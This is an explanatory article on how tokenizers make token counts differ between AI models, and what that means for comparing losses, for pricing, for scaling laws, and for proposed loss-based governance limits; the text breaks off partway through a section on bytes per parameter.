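# Why Token Counts Cannot Be Compared: Tokens in AI Scaling, Pricing and Governance

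## What a token is and why the same text gives different counts

A token is a piece of text that a language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, handles as one unit. It is often a short word or part of a longer one, but it can also be a punctuation mark, a few digits or a run of spaces. Before the model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens and gives each one a number. The tokenizer also turns the numbers the model produces back into text. Tokenizers differ between model families, so a page of English may be 600 tokens for one model and 900 for another.

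Tokens began as an internal detail of model design. Researchers then used them to measure training data, and companies began to charge for AI by the token and to state in tokens how much text a model can take into account at once. More recently, tokens have appeared in laws, national statistics and a tax proposal. Most of these uses treat a token as a roughly fixed amount of text, but that amount can vary widely depending on how the tokenizer divides text into pieces.

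### Building a vocabulary

A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next piece of text. The list of possible pieces, called the vocabulary, has to be finite because the model stores a row of numbers for each piece and computes a score for each one at every step.

A fixed vocabulary of whole words can't cover everything people write. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) puts the usual vocabulary of translation systems at the time at 30,000 to 50,000 words, but the number of words people use has no upper limit. Of 100 rare words sampled from the paper's German training text, 56 were compounds and 21 were names, and speakers coin both all the time. Single characters would cover everything, but they turn a text into a very long sequence, and *TokEval* (Meister, 2026) points out that longer sequences require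 much more computation in training and in use. Nearly all current models therefore use pieces between characters and whole words.

The usual way to choose those pieces is byte-pair encoding (BPE), which Sennrich and colleagues adapted from a 1994 data-compression method. The vocabulary starts as single characters. A program counts how often each pair of neighbouring symbols occurs in a sample of text, merges the most frequent pair into a new symbol, adds that symbol to the vocabulary and repeats the process. The developer decides only how many merges to make. The vocabulary size is the number of starting symbols plus the number of merges.

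The toy corpus that Sennrich and colleagues printed with their algorithm is small enough to work by hand. It contains "low" five times, "lower" twice, "newest" six times and "widest" three times. (Their version also marks the end of each word, which is left out here.) The pair e+s occurs nine times, six in "newest" and three in "widest". So does s+t; where pairs tie, take the one that comes first in the corpus. The merges then run:

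1. e + s → es (9 occurrences)
2. es + t → est (9)
3. l + o → lo (7)
4. lo + w → low (7)

Now take a different corpus, with "newer" six times, "wider" four times and "new" three times. The same procedure gives er (10), ne (9), new (9) and newer (6). If both vocabularies also contain the 26 letters of the alphabet, each has exactly 30 entries. Applied to two short sentences, with spaces ignored, they give these cuts:

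| Sentence | Vocabulary with es, est, lo, low | Vocabulary with er, ne, new, newer |
|---|---|---|
| newest is lowest | n·e·w·est  i·s  low·est (8 tokens) | new·e·s·t  i·s  l·o·w·e·s·t (12 tokens) |
| newer is wider | n·e·w·e·r  i·s  w·i·d·e·r (12 tokens) | newer  i·s  w·i·d·er (7 tokens) |

Both vocabularies can spell "lowest", one of them in two pieces, even though the word appears in neither corpus. This ability to spell unseen words made the method attractive. The table also shows why no fixed ratio converts one tokenizer's counts into another's. The vocabulary on the right uses 50% more tokens than the one on the left for "newest is lowest" and about 40% fewer for "newer is wider".

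### Bytes, and bytes per token

Most current tokenizers start from bytes instead of characters. A byte is the basic unit of computer storage, and UTF-8, the standard way to store text, uses a different number of bytes for different characters: one for an unaccented English letter or a digit, two for a Greek, Cyrillic or Arabic letter, three for most characters of Hindi, Thai, Chinese, Japanese and Korean, and four for most emoji. Only 256 different bytes exist, so a vocabulary that includes them all can spell any text. But characters that were rare in the training text may not have their own vocabulary entries, and these are split into several tokens. Chiu (2026), in *TokLens*, notes that a Japanese character without its own entry breaks into three tokens, one for each byte. Effects of this kind make some languages need far more tokens than others.

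Bytes also give a fixed measure to set tokens against. Bytes per token is the average number of bytes of text that one token covers: the size of a text in bytes divided by the number of tokens that a given tokenizer makes of it. Turned round, this gives an identity that holds for any text and any tokenizer:

tokens = bytes / (bytes per token)

Meister calculates bytes per token for a collection of texts by dividing total bytes by total tokens, because averaging the texts' separate ratios would give short texts too much weight. When two tokenizers are applied to the same text, their token counts are inversely proportional to their bytes per token. Chiu tested 24 tokenizers on English Wikipedia articles and found that they ranged from 4.3 characters per token (Meta's Llama 2) to 5.2 (Google's Gemma 2). Nearly every character in plain English is one byte, so a million bytes of such text is about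 233,000 tokens with Llama 2's tokenizer, 21% more than the 192,000 with Gemma 2's.

### What moves the count

Vocabulary size accounts for part of this difference. A larger vocabulary has room for longer pieces, so the same text takes fewer tokens. Llama 2 had 32,000 entries and Gemma 2 had 256,000. Among newer models, *Incremental BPE Tokenization* (2026) lists 128,000 for DeepSeek-V3.2, about 152,000 for Qwen3, 200,000 for Llama 4 and 262,144 for Gemma 3. Adding entries helps less as the vocabulary grows, because BPE merges the most frequent strings first and later entries cover rarer ones.

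Token counts depend on the text used to train the tokenizer as well as on the size of its vocabulary. *The Invisible Language Tax* (2026) nearly isolates the effect of the training text by comparing Tekken, the tokenizer of the French company Mistral, with a French-optimised prototype whose vocabulary is almost exactly the same size. The prototype needed at least 8% fewer tokens on French texts held back for the test, and at most 2% more on English. Playcode's *real price of frontier models* (2026), a set of counts by a company that resells access to AI models, found that OpenAI's tokenizer averages more characters per token in the programming language TypeScript (4.24) than in Rust (3.51). Playcode guesses that OpenAI trained it on a lot of web code, which seems plausible, though OpenAI has not described the training text.

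Token counts also depend on rules that apply before any merging. A tokenizer first splits text into words, runs of digits, punctuation and white space, and BPE never merges across two of these pieces (Zhang and Cao, *Delta Tokenizer*, 2026). This limits how much any vocabulary can reduce the count. The effect is clearest with digits. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) found that recent Claude models group digits in threes while Alibaba's Qwen2.5 takes them one at a time, so a forty-digit number is 14 tokens for Claude and 40 for Qwen2.5. Spaces can also change the count. With Claude, "3333 pears" takes one more token than "3333pears".

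Tokenizers also differ in their rules for letters. GPT-4o's rules split a programmer's name such as getUserName at its capitals. *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) reconstructs two Claude rule sets, and the newer one treats the same name as one run of letters. A rule with larger effects allows only letters within a word. In Hindi and many related scripts, vowel signs do not count as letters, so this rule splits words at those signs, however large the vocabulary. *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters* (2026) found such a rule in 63.3% of the 1,345 text-generation models it could classify on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models.

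Sennrich and colleagues ruled out merges across word boundaries for speed, and most tokenizers still do. Dropping that restriction lets a common phrase become a single token. *A Multi-Word Tokenizer for 204 Languages That Needs Fewer Tokens Than GPT-4o's* (2026) reports fewer tokens than GPT-4o's tokenizer on English and on 161 of 204 languages at the same vocabulary size, and on 203 of the 204 with a vocabulary of 524,288 entries. The tokenizer's developers have not yet trained models with it, so it is not yet known whether the shorter sequences help a model.

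### How far real tokenizers diverge

Roberts, Han and Albanie (2026) made the broadest measurement in *How Long Is a Piece of String?* They ran ten tokenizers, including those of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, DeepSeek, Llama 4 and Qwen, on eight kinds of text: essays, scientific papers, Python code, web pages, financial tables, random identifiers, the digits of π, and emoji. They took 50 samples of at least 1,000 characters from each kind and measured characters per token (strictly, Unicode code points per token), not bytes per token.

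For six of the eight kinds of text, token counts from the most and least compact tokenizers differed by roughly 20 to 50%. For digits and emoji, they differed by 100%. The digit figure is, if anything, low, because GPT-4o's rules group up to three digits into a token while Qwen's take one at a time, so Qwen needs about three times as many tokens for a long unbroken number. All the essays are by one author and all the code is from one software project, so a different selection would shift the numbers somewhat, but it would hardly close gaps of this size.

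The kind of text made a larger difference than the tokenizer. Characters per token were lowest for emoji and highest for essays or code, and for most models the gap was nearly tenfold. Even within ordinary prose, a token covered about 25% more characters in essays than in scientific papers. An emoji is one character but usually four bytes, so the tenfold gap would shrink to roughly two and a half times if measured in bytes per token. The choice of unit doesn't affect the comparison between tokenizers, because a given text has the same number of characters and bytes whichever tokenizer is used.

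Roberts and colleagues also tested the rule of thumb, given in both OpenAI's and Google's documentation, that one token is about four characters or 0.75 words. Using a list of the 10,000 most frequent English words, they found that Claude and Gemini stayed well above 0.75 words per token for the first 5,000, so the rule overestimates their token counts for those words. DeepSeek and Mistral averaged about 0.6 over the whole list, so the rule underestimates theirs. For words picked at random from a dictionary, the figure fell to between 0.35 and 0.45. At 0.4 words per token, a thousand words make 2,500 tokens, compared with the 1,333 the rule predicts.

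This test somewhat understates the rule's accuracy, because it gives the ten-thousandth most common word the same weight as "the", while running text consists mostly of very common words. *Language Equality has a Price* (2026) measured about 1.4 tokens per English word on Wikipedia text for almost every model it covered, or 0.71 words per token, which is close to the rule. The rule works as a rough guide for everyday English with many tokenizers. It fails for code, tables, technical vocabulary and most other languages, and it can go out of date when tokenizers change. For a 2,115-character English passage that Playcode counted, four characters per token predicts 529 tokens. Claude's tokenizer of early 2026 produced 476, and its replacement produces 636.

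That replacement has also widened the spread in token counts since Roberts and colleagues took their measurements. In Playcode's counts for the same passage, GPT, Gemini and Grok are within about 1% of one another, while the new Claude tokenizer produces 40% more tokens than GPT's. On TypeScript, it produces 73% more.

### Which models share a tokenizer

Native tokens, meaning tokens as counted by a model's own tokenizer, are directly comparable between models that share a tokenizer. Such sharing is common. *Beyond Text Compression* (2025) suggests that some developers borrow a tokenizer probably because a good one is expensive to design and test. Llama 3's, for instance, was based on GPT-4's. Zhang and Cao found 146 public model repositories whose tokenizer file was bit-for-bit identical to one of the eleven they studied. Product names don't reliably show which models share a tokenizer.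 Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 have different ones, while models from three separate organisations use Mistral's.

Several of the most widely used tokenizers are not public. Somide (2026), in *The African Language Tax*, could inspect eleven tokenizers but relied on totals from the makers' counting services for Claude and Gemini. Anthropic's service returns only a total, while Google also lets outsiders list the individual tokens of a text. Roberts and colleagues could therefore show where Gemini's tokenizer splits a text but had to estimate where Claude's does. Anthropic's documentation calls its totals estimates, though they matched real bills exactly when Playcode checked them. OpenAI does publish its tokenizers. Its free software library, *tiktoken*, includes o200k_base, which its models have used since GPT-4o. OpenAI has not confirmed that GPT-6 uses it, but Willison (2026), a programmer who writes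 about language models, reports a test by William Liu in which seven models from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 gave identical counts on all 31 sample files.

| Models with the same tokenizer, late 2026 | Published? | Source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o to GPT-5.6, and very probably GPT-6 | Yes | Roberts and colleagues; Playcode; Willison |
| Claude Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, Sonnet 5, Fable and Mythos 5 to 5.2 | No | Anthropic's *Token counting*; Playcode |
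| Gemini 3, 3.6 and 3.7 Flash | No | Playcode |
| Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6 | Yes | Zhang and Cao |
| DeepSeek-V3 and V4 (V4 adds 465 special markers) | Yes | Zhang and Cao |
| GLM-4.7-Flash to GLM-5.3-Flash | Yes | Zhang and Cao |
| Mistral Large 3, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, the Swiss model Apertus | Yes | *Language Equality has a Price* |

Anyone can use a published tokenizer to recount the tokens in a text years later. Anthropic offers its counting service only for active models, so outsiders can no longer check a count once Anthropic retires the last model that uses the same tokenizer.

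### Text, computation, money and use

Whether these differences matter depends on what the count is meant to measure. For example, a company might replace its tokenizer with one that produces 30% more tokens from the same text, roughly the increase Anthropic gives for its 2026 change.

If the token count is used to measure the amount of text, it is now 30% too high by the old standard, even though no document has gotten longer. Converting to bytes or recounting everything with one reference tokenizer removes the error.

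If the token count is used to measure computation, the increase is mostly real. A given model does roughly the same arithmetic for each token, so 30% more tokens mean about 30% more work for that model. Token counts still can't be used to compare computation across models, because a large model does far more arithmetic per token than a small one.

If the price per token stays the same, the customer pays 30% more to send the same document, so the unchanged price list is misleading. The company could instead lower its price per token to offset the higher count, which would keep the bill the same.

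If the count were used to measure usage, it would show 30% growth without any additional customers or questions. Even with a single tokenizer, the number of tokens processed doesn't track the amount of new text. Programs that write code with a language model send the whole conversation again at every step. In 153,951 such requests that Zhang and Cao recorded, the typical request added about 1,500 characters to a conversation of roughly 100,000 tokens, so nearly all the input tokens were text that the model had already processed.

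## Comparing the losses of models with different tokenizers, 2019 to 2026

Token counts also affect the main measure of how well a language model has learned. Developers have the model predict text it has not seen and usually report its average error per token. If two models split that text into different numbers of tokens, their averages have different denominators, and the model with the lower average may not be the better predictor.

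### Loss and perplexity

The prediction loss at each position in a text is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that comes next. With logarithms to base 2, the loss is in bits, so a probability of 1/2 gives a loss of one bit, 1/8 gives three bits, and 1 gives zero. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) uses the example "I really like chocolate". The model reads the first three words, and the loss at the last word depends only on the probability it gave to "chocolate". Averaging over all tokens gives the loss per token, which researchers also call cross-entropy loss or log-perplexity. Perplexity is 2 raised to the power of this loss, so a loss of three bits per token is a perplexity of 2³ = 8. The model is then as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

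Two models with different tokenizers can predict a word equally well but have different losses per token. Suppose one model has "lowest" as a single token and gives it a probability of 1/64, while another splits it into "low" and "est" and gives each piece a probability of 1/8. Multiplying the second model's probabilities also gives 1/64, so both models need six bits for the word. But the first model has a loss of six bits per token and a perplexity of 64, while the second has a loss of three bits per token and a perplexity of 8.

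The bias towards small vocabularies is easiest to see in an untrained model. Such a model gives each of the V tokens in its vocabulary a probability of about 1/V, so its loss per token is about log V, whatever the text. That is about 15 bits with Llama 2's 32,000 entries, 18 with Gemma 2's 256,000, and 8 for a model that reads single bytes. The byte model's loss is less than half that of the model with Gemma 2's vocabulary, though neither has learned anything. Training doesn't remove the problem, because a longer token carries more text and is usually harder to guess.

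### Dividing by bytes

The language researcher Sabrina Mielke set out the usual remedy in April 2019, in the blog post "Can you compare perplexity across different segmentations?" Average losses are comparable as long as their denominator doesn't depend on how the model cuts the text. In *Fair comparisons for generative language models*, the summary of a talk, Mielke recalls writing the post in anger at a paper's claim that its results couldn't be compared with earlier work because the segmentation differed.

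Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where to Find Them*, trace such units back to Claude Shannon, who measured English in bits per letter in 1951. Bytes became the usual choice for language models around 2020, when The Pile, an 800-gigabyte collection of training text, adopted bits per byte as its preferred measure. Bits per byte is the total loss on a text, in bits, divided by the text's length in bytes:

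bits per byte = tokens per byte × bits per token

The example below uses the million bytes of English that came to about 233,000 tokens with Llama 2's tokenizer and 192,000 with Gemma 2's. Its losses per token are invented.

| | Model with Llama 2's tokenizer | Model with Gemma 2's tokenizer |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 233,000 | 192,000 |
| Bits per token | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| Perplexity | 8.0 | 11.3 |
| Total bits | 699,000 | 672,000 |
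| Bits per byte | 0.70 | 0.67 |

The model on the right looks clearly worse per token but is slightly better per byte. It would remain better per byte at any loss below 3.64 bits per token.

A compression program that used a model's probabilities could store the text in about as many bits as the total, so a model with lower bits per byte would compress the text further. The million bytes would shrink to roughly 87,000 with the first model and 84,000 with the second.

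Evaluation software now routinely compares the losses of models with different tokenizers. Marin is an open project for training language models, and its documentation, *Perplexity gap analysis*, describes assigning each token's loss to the bytes the token covers, so that two models can be compared on the same piece of text.

Some error remains because the usual loss counts only the token sequence that the tokenizer produces, while the model also gives some probability to other sequences that spell the same text. If a vocabulary contains "lowest", "low" and "est", for example, the model can produce "lowest" as one token or two. Cao and Rimell (2021), in *You should evaluate your language model on marginal likelihood over tokenisations*, argued for adding up the probabilities of all the sequences. The correction is usually small, because the tokenizer's own sequence has nearly all of the total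 probability, but it can matter for long, complex words and for text unlike the training data.

Comparisons between languages are less reliable. The same content takes more bytes in some scripts than in others, so the same number of bits can give quite different figures per byte. Using translations of the same sentences doesn't fully solve this. Poelman and de Lhoneux (2026) point out that these measures depend on the exact wording, and two sentences with the same meaning can differ in how predictable their wording is.

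### Untrained models do not tie

In a November 2026 paper, Schaeffer and Koyejo argue that bits per byte is neither independent of the tokenizer nor a fair way to compare tokenizers, contrary to eight works they quote. They test this with the same untrained model used to discredit loss per token. If bits per byte were independent of the tokenizer, they reason, models that have learned nothing should all get the same score.

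For an untrained model, bits per byte is tokens per byte times log V. A larger vocabulary lowers the token count and raises the cost of each token, and these effects don't cancel. Schaeffer and Koyejo trained a BPE tokenizer on 10 gigabytes of English web text and calculated the score at every vocabulary size from 256 to 1,048,576. Three points on that curve show the pattern (the bytes per token follow from their figures):

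| Vocabulary | Bits per token | Bytes per token | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 (single bytes) | 8.0 | 1.0 | 8.00 |
| 24,114 (the best score) | 14.6 | 4.5 | 3.24 |
| 1,048,576 | 20.0 | 5.1 | 3.93 |

Increasing the vocabulary from 24,114 entries to a million raises the compute per token by 37% but reduces the number of tokens by only 12%. The best vocabulary size depends heavily on the text: about 8,000 entries for code, 27,000 for French, 117,000 for Russian and 504 for Hindi. For Chinese, the score was still falling very slightly at the end of the range.

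The tokenization algorithm also affects the loss. Even an untrained model scores better with SuperBPE, a variant of BPE that merges across word boundaries, than with ordinary BPE. Its loss on English is 0.88 bits per byte lower when comparing two published tokenizers with 200,000 entries each.

These scores differ because the BPE tokenizer has already learned which strings are common. It gives them their own tokens, so a model that picks tokens at random produces "the" far more often than one that picks letters at random. Schaeffer and Koyejo confirm this with a tokenizer that learns nothing from data and cuts text into blocks of k bytes. An untrained model using it scores exactly 8 bits per byte for every k.

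It is less clear how much this matters for trained models. A gap between untrained models may not persist after training, because the model that starts behind can learn from the training text much of what a better tokenizer gave the other model at the start. The result refutes the claim that bits per byte removes every effect of the tokenizer, but it doesn't show that any particular ranking of trained models is wrong.

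### Bits per byte and task scores

Researchers often treat lower loss as a sign of a more capable model, so Schaeffer and Koyejo also checked this in trained models. They used models released by Meister, which share a 24-layer architecture and were trained on the same documents in the same order, but with 85 different tokenizers. On four benchmarks, they compared each model's score with its bits per byte on the problems and reference answers. Lower bits per byte is better, so if it predicted scores well, the correlation would be close to −1.

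| Benchmark | Task | Correlation with bits per byte |
|---|---|---|
| BLiMP | Telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones | +0.02 |
| MBPP | Writing short programs | −0.22 |
| HumanEval | Writing short programs | −0.28 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics problems | −0.30 |

Even the strongest of these explains less than a tenth of the variation in scores, and the uncertainty ranges for BLiMP and MBPP include zero.

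Noise partly explains the weak correlations. Scores varied only 1.2 to 2.4 times as much across tokenizers as between repeated runs. At 1.2 times, even a perfect measure of a model's underlying skill would correlate with its score at only about 0.55. But at 2.4 times, it could correlate at up to about 0.9. BLiMP also had the least noisy scores, yet its correlation was the weakest.

A further explanation is that a test score reflects only some of the bits a model needs to produce the correct answer. One multiple-choice question in the paper asks which piece of safety equipment keeps mould spores out of the respiratory system, and the correct option is "breathing mask". The bits needed for that answer divide exactly into those for giving any of the four listed options, those for choosing the mask among them, and those for the precise wording. Accuracy depends only on the choice. For an untrained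 model on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, the average correct answer takes about 135 bits at the most favourable vocabulary size, and about 95 of those are needed to give any listed option.

The same pattern holds after training. Schaeffer and Koyejo examined 49 released models from two collections on four benchmarks, scoring each model once on the correct option's letter and once on its text. In all 16 comparisons, the choice between options accounted for less than half of the difference in bits per byte between tokenizers. The eight comparisons that used letters are weak evidence, because every model performed at chance. In the eight that used answer text, the share ranged from 3% to 46%.

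In Meister's own analysis, bits per byte correlated with how evenly and predictably a tokenizer uses its vocabulary, with rank correlations of up to 0.80. Task accuracy correlated with structural features, such as how the tokenizer handles digits and line breaks. A tokenizer can therefore improve a model's bits per byte without improving its arithmetic.

Loss predicts ability much better across models that differ in more than the tokenizer. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov adjusted the log-perplexity of 19 open reasoning models, with between 8 billion and a trillion parameters, to remove the dependence on the tokenizer. Adjusted log-perplexity and release date together explained 90% of the variation in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. The release date accounts for part of that 90%.

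The two findings are compatible. Ivanov's models differ widely in size and training, which affect both loss and ability. Meister's models are nearly equal, and small differences in their bits per byte are a poor guide to which one will do better on a task. A developer choosing between two tokenizers is comparing models like Meister's, and needs to run the tasks as well as measure bits per byte.

### Two measures that disagree

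Some researchers use a different correction, the unigram-normalized loss, which Roh and colleagues proposed in 2020. To calculate it, they divide each token's overall frequency by the probability the model gives that token, take the logarithm, and average over tokens. A model that predicts tokens from their frequencies alone scores zero, and better models score below zero. Tao and colleagues used this loss in 2024 to estimate how large a vocabulary a model of a given size should have. To support using it, they reported a correlation of 0.989 between the loss and bits per character, which on a single text is bits per byte times a constant.

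That correlation came from pooling models of very different sizes, from 33 million to 1.13 billion parameters outside the vocabulary. Larger models do better on both measures, so the two rise and fall together even if every change of vocabulary that improves one worsens the other. Schaeffer and Koyejo read the 56 data points off the published chart and subtracted the average for each model size. The correlation fell to 0.057, and it stayed between 0.046 and 0.067 when every point was shifted by up to a pixel to allow for small errors in reading the chart. Within single sizes, the correlation ranged from −0.61 to +0.48.

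The disagreement affects practical decisions. For every model size, bits per character was lowest at the largest vocabulary tested, 96,256 entries, while the unigram-normalized loss was lowest somewhere between 10,240 and 48,128. The algebra shows why they part:

unigram-normalized loss = bytes per token × (bits per byte of the model − bits per byte of the frequency-only model)

The frequency-only model uses the same tokenizer, so changing the tokenizer changes all three quantities on the right. The result again depends on bytes per token, which Mielke's principle had removed.

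### Why no measure can do everything

Schaeffer and Koyejo then prove that the search for a completely neutral measure can't succeed. They list what one would want from it:

- **Truth wins.** For a given tokenizer, a model that matches the true probabilities of text gets a better expected score than any other model.
- **Same predictions, same score.** If two models give every text the same probability, they score the same, however their tokenizers cut the text.
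- **Untrained models tie.** Models that have learned nothing score the same with every tokenizer.

No measure has all of these properties if the untrained models make different predictions, as they do with ordinary BPE vocabularies. To prove this, we call the tokenizers A and B.

1. Suppose that the text really does follow the probabilities of the untrained model with tokenizer A. That model is then exactly right.
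2. Build another model on tokenizer A that gives every text the same probability as the untrained model with tokenizer B. This is possible because tokenizers of this kind lose no information, so a model on A can reproduce any set of probabilities for texts.
3. Because truth wins, the copy scores worse than the untrained model with A.
4. Because the copy makes the same predictions as the untrained model with B, those two score the same.
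5. The untrained model with B therefore scores worse than the untrained model with A, and they do not tie.

Bits per byte has the first two properties, but untrained models with different tokenizers no longer tie. Subtracting each tokenizer's untrained score from the trained model's bits per byte restores the tie, but two models that make identical predictions can then get different scores. The adjusted score measures how much a model improved during training, so it is useful for studying training but misleading for comparing finished models.

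Tomasz Limisiewicz, lead author of one of the eight quoted works, had already replied to the argument in a 13-post thread on X in October. The paper itself also contains a good defence of bits per byte, since it accepts that the measure correctly gives the number of bits a tokenizer and model together need to encode a text. For most comparisons between finished models, the tie seems the right property to give up. Users get the tokenizer and the model as a package, and if the tokenizer contributes knowledge of common strings, the package does predict text better.

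### OpenAI's loss record

The choice of unit became a matter of safety policy in November 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's record of log-perplexity back to GPT-3.5 and proposed perplexity as a common measure for AI developers. As Kaplan (2026) describes the proposal in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, companies would adopt limits based on loss and other measurements, and commit not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone.

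The record covers base models, which have not yet had the later training that teaches them to act as assistants and solve problems. Raschka reads its unit as the average negative natural log-probability of the next token, which is a loss per token rather than bits per byte. The test text is a fixed set of OpenAI's own code that the company kept out of training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the AI evaluator METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and by about 0.156 a year after a break in February 2026, roughly seven times as fast.

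OpenAI changed its tokenizer during this period, from cl100k in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to o200k in GPT-4o. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) raises the concern that the chart may not correct for this. As a hypothetical example, if log-perplexity stood at 0.60 and the new tokenizer cut the test code into 4% fewer tokens, the loss per token would rise to 0.625 with identical predictions. That rise would cancel more than a year's progress at the early rate. An uncorrected chart would then make progress before 2026 look slower than it was and the later acceleration look sharper.

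The acceleration itself is much harder to explain by a change of tokenizer. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3, long after OpenAI switched to o200k, which it has very probably kept up to GPT-6. The switch therefore puts the factor of seven in some doubt, but not the acceleration in early 2026.

Other objections concern the cause of the turn. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research at once. If so, the steep line shows a company catching up and need not continue. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the use of code distorts the record, because recent models train on more of it. Ivanov's results count against this, since perplexities on code, web text and a mixed collection correlated strongly across the open models and gave much the same answer.

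METR has also looked at why capability indices show no similar break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR, in a note of 5 December, hypothesises that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens.

Comparing losses between companies requires more care than comparing them within one. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered OpenAI on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve. Anthropic's 2026 tokenizer raised token counts by 30%, which would lower a model's loss per token by 23% even if its predictions did not change. A shared limit in loss per token would be stricter for companies whose tokenizers produce short tokens, and a company could move away from the limit by adopting longer ones. Measuring bits per byte on an agreed text would prevent this.

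It would not make loss a complete measure of what a model can do. Ivanov notes that a model that never produces the letter Z would have infinite perplexity but could be arbitrarily capable. Training after pretraining also increases capability. Ivanov estimates that open models at a fixed perplexity gain 6.9 points a year on the Epoch index, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall. If the same holds for the leading companies, a cap on perplexity would at most halve the pace of progress.

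## Scaling laws that count data in tokens, 2020 to 2026

Developers also use loss to plan a model before they train it. A scaling law is a formula that predicts loss from model size, the amount of training text and the computation used. Researchers fit it to many small training runs and extrapolate to larger ones. A developer with a fixed budget can use it to decide how large a model to train and on how much text. The best-known laws count text in tokens, so the result depends on the tokenizer.

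### The rule of 20 tokens per parameter

Kaplan, now at Anthropic, and colleagues published scaling laws for language models in 2020. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind revised them in 2022, fitting the loss L with this formula:

L = E + P / N^p + Q / D^q

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and D is the number of training tokens. The other constants come from the fit, including E, the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and training text. The second term shrinks as N grows, and the third shrinks as D grows.

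A budget limits both at once, because training compute is approximately

C = 6ND

The unit of compute is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point. For each token, the model uses about two FLOPs per parameter to make its prediction, and training uses about four more per parameter to calculate how to adjust the parameters.

With C fixed, a larger model has to make do with fewer tokens. The lowest loss within that limit comes from

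N ∝ C^(q/(p+q)) and D ∝ C^(p/(p+q))

If p and q are equal, the numbers of parameters and tokens both grow with the square root of the compute budget, so their ratio stays constant. Hoffmann and colleagues found something close to this, with an optimum of about 20 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, a budget of 10²⁰ FLOP is enough to train a model of 0.91 billion parameters on 18.3 billion tokens.

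The ratio of tokens to parameters also depends on which parameters a researcher counts. A model's embedding table holds one row of numbers for each vocabulary entry, and Kaplan's and Hoffmann's laws differ partly because only one includes it. Meister trained models of 1.27 billion parameters on about 9.2 billion tokens, following a rule of 10.5 tokens per parameter that counts only 879 million of each model's parameters. The same run comes to 7.3 tokens per parameter if all parameters are counted, and 13.5 if all the vocabulary tables are left out.

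### The tokenizer inside the constant

Hoffmann's law covers a single tokenizer. Writing T for bytes per token, the number of tokens is bytes / T, and the last term of the formula becomes

Q / D^q = Q × T^q / bytes^q

The exponent q is the same in both units, but the constant in front of it now contains T, as does the figure of 20. At 10²⁰ FLOP, the rule gives 18.3 billion tokens for any tokenizer. That is 83 gigabytes of English with Llama 3's tokenizer, at 4.57 bytes per token, and 112 gigabytes with SuperBPE, at 6.16 bytes per token. SuperBPE's tokens can span several words.

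The algebra can't show which of those amounts is better. A tokenizer with longer tokens lets the model process more text for the same compute, and a developer could use the saved compute for more text, a larger model or both. Finding the best split requires new training runs.

Chaofan Tao and colleagues made the first correction in 2024 by adding vocabulary size to the scaling law. They concluded that larger models should have larger vocabularies. But their experiments couldn't isolate the effect of bytes per token, because a larger BPE vocabulary both lengthens tokens and adds rows to the embedding table, which take up parameters and compute.

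### Changing bytes per token alone

Limisiewicz, Pagnoni and colleagues (2026), in *Compute Optimal Tokenization*, separated the two effects with a byte latent transformer, a model that reads and writes bytes but does most of its work on longer segments. It has three parts:

1. A small encoder groups the bytes into segments.
2. A large central model processes the segments, as an ordinary model processes tokens.
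3. A small decoder turns the result back into predictions of single bytes.

The segments serve as tokens. A new segment starts wherever the entropy of the next byte, a measure of how hard it is to predict, exceeds a threshold. Raising the threshold makes the segments longer and fewer. This doesn't change the number of parameters, so researchers can choose the average segment length freely. Limisiewicz and colleagues used averages of 1, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 12 bytes. They estimate that ordinary BPE covers only averages of about 3 to 4.5 bytes.

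They trained 988 of these latent models, with 50 million to 6.7 billion parameters, on compute budgets from 5 × 10¹⁸ to 2 × 10²¹ FLOP. To see whether the results carried over to conventional tokenizers, they trained another 320 models. These used single characters (1.01 bytes per token), Llama 3's BPE vocabulary (4.57), the same vocabulary with 75% or 90% of its entries disabled (4.16 and 3.71), and SuperBPE (6.16). The main runs used plain English web text, and every test passage had the same length in bytes.

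For each budget and each value of T, they trained models of several sizes. With the budget fixed, a larger model trained on less text, so the loss first fell and then rose as size increased. They fitted a parabola to these losses and took its lowest point as the optimum.

### About 60 bytes per parameter

The first law that Limisiewicz and colleagues fitted to these optima gives the best amount of training text in bytes, B\*, for a budget C:

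B\* = B₀ × C^a × T^b

Since the number of tokens is B/T, the compute formula becomes C = 6NB/T. Solving it for the best model size N\*, and then dividing, gives

N\* = C^(1−a) × T^(1−b) / (6B₀)

B\* / N\* = 6B₀² × C^(2a−1) × T^(2b−1)

The exponent b settles which unit belongs in the rule. Suppose that a new tokenizer doubles the bytes per token and so halves the compute needed for each byte:

- **If b were 1**, the developer should spend the whole saving on text. The model would stay the same size and train on twice as many bytes, which is the same number of tokens. Tokens per parameter would be constant, as the 20-token rule implies.
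- **If b were 0.5**, the developer should divide the saving equally. Text and model would both grow by 41%. Bytes per parameter would be constant, and tokens per parameter would halve.

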